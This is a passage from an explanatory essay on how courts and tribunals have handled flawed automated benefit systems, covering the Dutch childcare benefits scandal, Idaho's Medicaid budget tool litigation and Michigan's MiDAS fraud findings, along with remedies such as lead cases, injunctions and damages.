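Many parents never got a ruling. Schuurmans (2021), a law professor who advised on the Council's review of its conduct, was shocked to learn that appellants had withdrawn 21.2% of cases before the hearing and 5.1% at or after it. Some may have withdrawn because the office conceded. But parents also had good reason to withdraw if their lawyers explained that the highest court always sided with the office.

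On 23 October 2019 the Council changed its position in two rulings. It held that parents who had paid part of the cost could be entitled to part of the benefit, and that the office had to consider whether recovering the full amount would be disproportionate. The legislation had not changed, so the Council could have read it this way years earlier.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the administrative courts had neglected their duty to protect individuals. The next month, Van Ettekoven (2021), president of the Council's judicial division, explained in a legal journal why the judges had considered the strict all-or-nothing rule mandatory, but accepted that they could have acted sooner. The Council then examined its case law and how its judges had reached their decisions. Its main conclusion, according to its annual report, Raad van State's *Jaarverslag 2021*, was that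 it had kept to the rule for too long.

Few top courts have examined their own mistakes so publicly, but the Council did so at Parliament's request, two years after it changed its case law. By then, parents had lost homes and jobs over debts that the Council had upheld.

### The rule and the risk score

In the childcare scandal, which people often describe as the work of an algorithm, software helped the office choose which parents to check. How much a parent owed after a check depended on the all-or-nothing rule, which the algorithm did not create.

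The benefits office had used a machine-learning risk model since 2013. Officials manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications without knowing why the model had picked them. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model discriminated by using whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator. The office's fraud teams also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency. Many of the worst cases began with these teams rather than with a risk score.

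The rule and the way the office selected parents for checks made each other's effects worse. Random selection would have spared foreign parents the extra checks, but the rule would still have bankrupted people over small errors. If the Council had insisted on proportionate repayments from the start, a parent with €300 missing would have faced a debt she could probably pay, though the selection would still have been discriminatory.

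Individual appeals brought the rule before the judges, but not how the office selected parents. The file showed what the parent had paid and what the office demanded, and gave the judges no reason to ask how she had been chosen. Even the change of course in 2019 did not address the selection. In DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), Aleid Wolfsen, chairman of the data protection authority, accused the Council itself of discrimination over its rulings against the victims. That seems too harsh if he meant that the judges knew about the selection. They are more open to criticism over the rule, because they had everything they needed to see that it was disproportionate.

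### How long tribunals take

The invented tribunal's backlog is plausible. In 2025 Britain's social security tribunal had well over 70,000 appeals waiting, and an appeal took around six months on average. Claimants won about 60% of the cases it decided at a hearing. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal (ART), which hears benefit appeals alongside visa and many other disputes, had more than 100,000 cases on hand by the second half of that year. Most were migration cases, which can take years, while benefit cases usually take months.

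The South African tribunal is faster than these two. GroundUp reports that it decides appeals in 60 to 90 days, although it handles far more of them than the other two combined. It is fast because it examines very little. A government can shorten queues by making appeals worse, so waiting times need to be read together with success rates and what evidence the tribunal accepts.

Generative AI could lengthen the queues by making appeals almost effortless to write. The clearest evidence so far comes from employment disputes, not challenges to government decisions. The president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, Adam Hatcher, has partly blamed AI tools for a steep rise in claims. In *Deysel v Electra Lift Co* (2025), a man used ChatGPT to draft a hopeless claim, which he filed about two and a half years late.

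In the invented example, 98,000 people with a good chance of winning never appealed. A chatbot that explained the refusal and drafted the form might have helped many of them, so it would be wrong to treat every AI-written appeal as a nuisance. But the same help would produce more appeals against correct decisions, and the tribunal could still hold only 10,000 hearings a year. Appeals can reach high volumes without AI. In South Africa, a simple online form and a new refusal every month were enough to produce a million appeals a month.

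### Turning many appeals into one answer

The simplest way to let other claimants use a correct decision is to publish it. If the early tribunal decisions against Robodebt had been public, later claimants could have cited them. The ART must now publish decisions that contain a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy. But a published decision on one person's debt does not require the agency to change anyone else's, and claimants without lawyers are unlikely to find it.

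When several appeals in Britain's social security tribunal raise the same issue, the judge can choose one or more lead cases to decide first and put the rest on hold. The decision on that issue then binds the parties to the other appeals, unless they persuade the tribunal within a month that it should not apply to them. If 5,000 people disputed the same calculation, the tribunal could hear one appeal thoroughly, with a good lawyer and perhaps an expert.

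The choice of lead case matters because a claimant with muddled payslips or no lawyer could lose a point that others would have won, while everyone else waits. The agency can also try to end a lead case by reversing its decision about that claimant, as the Australian government did when it cancelled Madeleine Masterton's alleged debt under Robodebt. A tribunal should therefore pick several cases, so that it can continue if one settles. Lead cases bind only people who have appealed, so they help with overload but don't directly help people who haven't appealed.

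The ART's guidance and appeals panel is meant to influence decisions beyond the individual case. The tribunal's president can send it a case that raises an issue significant to administrative decision-making. A party unhappy with an ordinary decision can also ask the president to refer it to the panel. Other members must then take the panel's guidance into account in similar cases, though they do not have to follow it.

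The president's power could have made a difference to Robodebt, where the government avoided a higher ruling by not appealing against its defeats. A president who noticed that pattern could now send the next such case to the panel without waiting for either side. Noticing it is difficult because someone has to record what each refusal was based on and compare cases that different members hear in different cities.

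A ruling from a higher court carries the most weight because it binds the agency in every case. The ART can refer a question of law to the Federal Court during an appeal if its president agrees. In Britain, claimants can sometimes get a similar ruling through judicial review. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for four single mothers who sometimes received two monthly wages in one Universal Credit assessment period, usually because a payday fell at a weekend. The Department for Work and Pensions objected that changing its automated system would be expensive, but the judges held that its refusal to find a solution was irrational. Within months, ministers changed the regulations for the women and other monthly-paid workers.

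Such a ruling can still be narrow. In 2021 the same court ruled against a woman paid every four weeks who had challenged a related rule on the benefit cap, which suggests Nora could find it hard to rely on the earlier victory. A higher court can also be wrong, and the Dutch Council of State gave thousands of parents the same wrong answer for eight years. In Robodebt, by contrast, many tribunal members gave the right answer, but none could make it binding in other cases. A system that binds everyone to one ruling therefore needs a way for lower judges to report that the results look unjust, and a top court willing to reconsider before Parliament asks it to.

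A single ruling works best when the agency has made an error of law. A court can decide once that a loan is not income, but someone still has to find out which of several million South African deposits were loans. When the error comes from old data or a bad prediction, a lead case may show that the system is unreliable without showing what each person was entitled to. Only the agency has the records to reopen every affected decision.

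British law gives it little reason to do so. Under section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998, when a higher tribunal or court finds that the department has misread the law, the ruling generally helps people who did not appeal only from the date it was made. If the agency in the invented example lost a test case under this rule, the 98,400 people with uncorrected errors could get the right amount in future, but most would never recover what they had already lost.

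## Stopping a system and compensating people: Idaho and Michigan

A claimant who wins an argument about the software may still gain little, because the result depends on what the court orders. A ruling on Nora's income could cancel only the agency's decision to refuse her, or it could require the agency to rewrite its program. Courts can make five main kinds of order and often combine them.

| Order | Whom it can help | What it leaves undone |
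|---|---|---|
| Cancelling one decision | The person who sued | The program, and everyone else's decisions |
| Declaring a rule or method unlawful | Everyone subject to it | Repayment, and the design of a lawful replacement |
| Suspending a system or its effects | Everyone the order covers, often quickly | The fault itself, and most losses already suffered |
| Ordering a redesign under supervision | Future claimants, if the agency finishes the work | Past losses |
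| Awarding damages | People who prove a loss or share in a settlement | The system, which the agency may keep using |

If the refusal had led to Nora's eviction, cancelling it might get her back pay but no compensation for losing her home. English courts do not award damages merely because a decision was unlawful, so she would need another ground for claiming them, such as negligence or a breach of her human rights. Lawyers call a challenge to the legality of a decision a public law claim. Claims for compensation usually fall under private law, much of which applies to both agencies and companies.

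### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for help at home for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for a place in an institution. Each year an assessor records how much help a person needs with things like eating and using the toilet. Software turns the answers into a budget that caps the cost of the person's care, starting with a fixed sum and adding or subtracting an amount for each answer. One woman's calculation for 2011–12 began at $24,476.75. The software took off $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

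In July 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare sent notices cutting people's budgets, in some cases by more than half, according to Courthouse News. The notices did not explain why. Officials first called the formula a trade secret, then offered to show it to 12 residents who promised to keep it confidential, the Associated Press (2016) reports. The residents refused. Their lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in January 2012.

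Judge B. Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts for the people who had sued. The department then stopped sending faulty notices to the claimants but kept sending them to everyone else, according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group representing the claimants. The claimants therefore asked for a class action. Winmill agreed and extended the order to all roughly 3,600 people in the programme.

### What the budget records revealed

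The order also required the department to let claimants copy specified documents behind their budgets, and the claimants' lawyers questioned department staff under oath. They learned, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), that the department had started with 3,512 participants' records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had identity numbers that matched nothing in the department's systems. One record gave a person's budget as $24 million. The analysts loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733 of them because the others lacked assessment data.

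Those 733 records were about 21% of the original set. Winmill's figure of 66% for the discarded data seems to leave out the first 1,300 records lost, so it understates how much was discarded.

The department argued that 733 records were still enough for statistically significant results. But a large sample helps only if the missing records resemble the ones that remain. The department's own analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially under-represented, probably because of a change in its record-keeping. Winmill reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were also unknown errors and poor quality control.

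Officials estimated that the tool gave too little to as many as 10% or 15% of participants, or 360 to 540 people. When the department still allowed a human to reconsider budgets, 62% of those reconsidered went up, although people with inadequate budgets were presumably the most likely to ask. The department had never checked how many people received too little. A manager testified that it had always intended to test the tool regularly, but had received legal advice to stop testing and improving it during the lawsuit. That advice may have protected the department from damaging evidence, but it also delayed the tool's repair.

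In March 2016 Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, in breach of due process. His ruling faulted the calculation itself, whereas most American rulings on automated decisions fault a letter or a hearing. He could rely on the department's admissions, so he did not have to settle the dispute between the two sides' experts about how to correct the tool. He told the department to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly.

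Winmill also dealt with appeals. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the department relied on volunteers to help them. It also barred people from using the assessor's scoring booklet at hearings, because a publisher owned the copyright. He required the department to find each person a suitable representative before it confirmed a cut, and to let people use the relevant parts of the booklet, under a confidentiality order if necessary. In June, the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gave participants the right to inspect and copy the department's past, present and future budget methods, including the software and data it had relied on.

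### Ten years without a replacement

The two sides settled later in 2016, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised a new tool and aimed to finish it within two years. Meanwhile, people could keep the highest budget they had received since 1 July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

When the department had not finished by 2020, the judge set a deadline of June 2022. The department had chosen an assessment called the SIS-A as the basis for the new budgets. In 2021 the claimants' lawyers asked for its user's manual to be available to participants in some cases, but the association that publishes the SIS-A refused. The court ruled for the claimants in August 2023. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) quotes the court's holding that making budget decisions with the assessment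 while hiding its manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". The court confirmed the ruling in March 2024. The publisher would no longer work with Idaho, so the department had to choose another assessment.

In November 2024, Winmill appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the parties carry out a settlement and reports to the judge. The following March, Winmill found the department in contempt for missing the deadline. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) records the department's excuse that new federal funding conditions would have made it run the old and new assessments side by side. Winmill objected that the department had decided on its own to delay, when it could have looked for more money or asked him for more time. But he ordered it only to pay the claimants' lawyers for a year of monitoring.

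He did not blame the department for choosing the SIS-A, because a working group that included the claimants' lawyers had reviewed it and apparently nobody had foreseen the dispute over the manual. That was generous to everyone involved, because his 2016 ruling had dealt with almost the same problem, a publisher's secret assessment booklet. The group therefore had good reason to ask about access before it recommended a tool.

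By September 2025 the department had shortlisted three assessments and expected to announce its choice by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. But in January 2026 the department described itself as "back to square one" and still working to identify a new model, in the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). No replacement appears to have been in use by early December 2026, more than ten years after Winmill ruled against the old one.

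The interim protection has worked much better than the redesign. The department was still using the old tool in 2025, but the protection spared thousands of people the 2011 cuts, and the judge needed no technical knowledge to order it. It probably does less for people who joined the programme later, because they have no budget from before the cuts.

The protection also covers only participants' budgets, not the rates the state pays care providers. In 2026 lawmakers cut those rates by $21.8 million, partly by withdrawing increases that some lawmakers said were meant for the new tool, according to Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). One provider warned that further cuts would probably force her to close. Participants whose budgets are protected may still struggle to find anyone to provide their care.

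### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to automatically accuse people of fraud and find them guilty. In a 2019 ruling, a federal appeals court summarised how claimants said it worked. MiDAS checked for conflicts between their records and their employers' reports. It could spread a person's pay for a quarter evenly across the weeks, including weeks without work, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, and could find fraud automatically if the person did not answer in time. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked.

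The penalty was four times the amount in dispute, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could owe $10,000 in all. Northern Express reports that Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits in 2013 while underemployed, got a bill for almost $9,000 and was later cleared. People had 30 days to contest a finding, after which the state could take money from their wages or tax refunds. Michigan's Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal and that many people had never received notice, according to Michigan Public (2016).

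Government Technology reported that records showed officials should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year before they stopped the automatic findings. The agency kept MiDAS after August 2015 but required a person to verify findings of fraud.

In December 2016 the state released a review of 22,427 automatic findings. The review found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases in all, so the review covered fewer than half. The next month the state moved the agency's head to "special projects", the Associated Press (2017) reported.

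A wider review ended in August 2017. WKAR (2017) reports that the state reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 fraud cases and promised refunds of $20.8 million. The state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before. Testimony submitted to the Maryland General Assembly states that the algorithm alone made 40,195 of the findings and that 85% of these, or about 34,000, were wrong. If those were among the 62,000, then about 10,000 of the other 22,000, in which a person had played some part, were also wrong, and adding a human reviewer would still have left a very high error rate.

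One woman told Bridge Michigan that the state was still taking her money even after it found that she had not committed fraud.

### Suing the state, its officials and its suppliers

Claimants brought three main lawsuits. They filed the first, *Zynda*, in federal court in April 2015, seeking changes to the system. In a settlement in early 2017, the state agreed to review past findings and not to resume fully automated findings.

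Getting compensation was harder, because a state is generally immune from claims for damages in federal court. The plaintiffs in *Bauserman* therefore sued in Michigan's courts in September 2015, relying on the state constitution's guarantee of due process. In *Cahoo*, a federal case from 2017, the plaintiffs sued individual officials and three companies: FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS; SAS, which supplied fraud-detection software; and CSG Government Solutions, which helped manage the project.

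The courts spent years on preliminary questions in *Bauserman*. The state argued that the claimants had missed a six-month deadline for giving notice of their claims. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six months ran from when the state took someone's money, not from when it accused them of fraud. Two of the three people who had brought the case could therefore continue, but the third could not, nor could others whose money the state had started taking too early to meet the deadline.

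In July 2022 the same court ruled by four votes to three that people can claim damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional right to due process. It allowed exceptions where the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or the legislature has provided an equally adequate remedy, but neither applied here. The dissenting judges thought the legislature should decide whether to create such a right. The majority has the better argument for people in this position, because a refund three years later does not make up for a missed rent payment or a bankruptcy. But the court decided only that the case could proceed, not that the use of MiDAS had violated anyone's rights.

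The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, slightly less than the refunds announced in 2017. People whose claims fell outside the time limit received none of the money, however much MiDAS had harmed them. The University of Michigan (2024) cites a report from the end of January 2024 that thousands of people were receiving settlements, more than eight years after the case began.

*Cahoo* did less for claimants. In 2019 the federal appeals court refused to give the officials immunity from the due process claim at that stage, because the rights to notice and a hearing were already clearly established. The ruling is useful since officials could not escape the claim just because software had made the individual findings. But no final judgment in the case held any of the three companies liable for MiDAS.

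Suppliers have a reasonable defence if they built what the agency asked for and officials chose to use the software without human review. The defence is much weaker if the supplier knew that its program misread the data and said nothing. A court needs the specifications, test results and correspondence to distinguish these situations, so a claimant may have to go through a long dispute over disclosure before learning which company to blame. Agencies could help by stating in their contracts who must test for wrongful findings and who pays for them.

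### Did liability make governments act?

Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, argue that the threat of liability finally made the Australian government give in over Robodebt, after tribunal decisions, press reports and official inquiries had seemingly failed to. They also say that litigation did the most to expose and change SyRI and MiDAS. They interviewed 20 people with experience of litigation, campaigning or technology law, found through their own networks and then through recommendations. Such interviews are good evidence of how lawyers choose cases, but they can't establish why a government gave in.

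The dates support only half of the argument. Tribunal rulings did fail to stop Robodebt, and Michigan's automatic findings continued even though very few survived an appeal. But the Australian government abandoned Robodebt when it conceded Deanna Amato's test case, which was mainly about whether her debt was lawful. The class action for damages began the day the scheme ended, although lawyers had announced two months earlier that they were preparing it. MiDAS stopped making findings on its own in August 2015, after *Zynda* was filed but a month before *Bauserman* was. In Idaho and in the SyRI case, claimants won against the systems without any award of damages.

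The threat of a court order binding the agency in every case therefore seems to have mattered more than the threat of having to pay compensation. There were other pressures too, including the US Department of Labor's involvement in Michigan. Damages claims were more useful after a scheme had ended. Without *Bauserman*, Michigan could have returned the money it took without compensating people for the harm.

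Money also determines which cases lawyers can bring. The lawyers Fraser and Stardust interviewed look for claims that offer damages, because these attract commercial funders and firms willing to take the risk. Negligence especially appeals to them because the claimant does not have to prove what an official knew or intended. Australian discrimination claims produce small awards and are harder to prove, so a challenge to a biased score may be less likely to attract funding than a challenge to a false debt, even if the score does as much harm. Some interviewees add a less certain public interest argument to a conventional claim, which gives the client another way to win and the court a chance to develop the law.

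### Judges, budgets and settlements

The best evidence against court-supervised redesign comes from Winmill, who wrote after 13 years on the case that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements" meant to reform whole departments. He could set a deadline for a new budget tool, but he could not choose an assessment, persuade its publisher to cooperate or find the staff to run it. The claimants asked him to let people set their budgets through individual care plans until the new tool was ready. He refused, partly because the department said this would take as much work as finishing the tool.

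His experience is a reason for judges to order results they can check and leave the design to the agency. A court could forbid cuts until an independent test shows that the tool gives adequate budgets to a stated share of people, including those with unusual needs. The agency would have a reason to finish the tool, and nobody would lose care because of a delay. The judge would still need help to set the standard but would not have to manage the project.

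Another objection is that damages take money from public services. This is a weak objection to refunds, because the agency was never entitled to spend penalties it wrongly collected. The testimony in Maryland describes MiDAS as bringing Michigan a "cash windfall". Compensation for distress or a lost home does compete with other spending, and people who rely on benefits may suffer if the government cuts services to pay for it. But without compensation, the people the agency wrongly accused bear all the harm from its mistake. Making suppliers pay would only partly protect the public budget, because they would probably raise their prices or insist that the state cover their losses.

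Settlements can also leave the law unclear. The law professor Lyria Bennett Moses told Fraser and Stardust in an interview that it is hard to correct a systemic error through litigation when the parties can always settle. The claimant may sensibly prefer money now to a precedent for other people. In another interview, Terry Carney, the former tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt, said that powerful opponents can settle cases one by one to avoid a judgment that would change the law.

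The timing of a settlement affects how much legal precedent a case leaves. The first Robodebt class action settled before trial, and Fraser and Stardust note that the resulting orders made no binding law. In Idaho and Michigan, the claimants obtained important rulings before settling. Other courts can cite Winmill's finding that an unreliable formula violated due process, though they need not follow it. Michigan's lower courts must follow the 2022 ruling on damages, which took seven years to obtain, so people whom the state's software wrongly accuses in future will not have to establish again that they can sue for damages.
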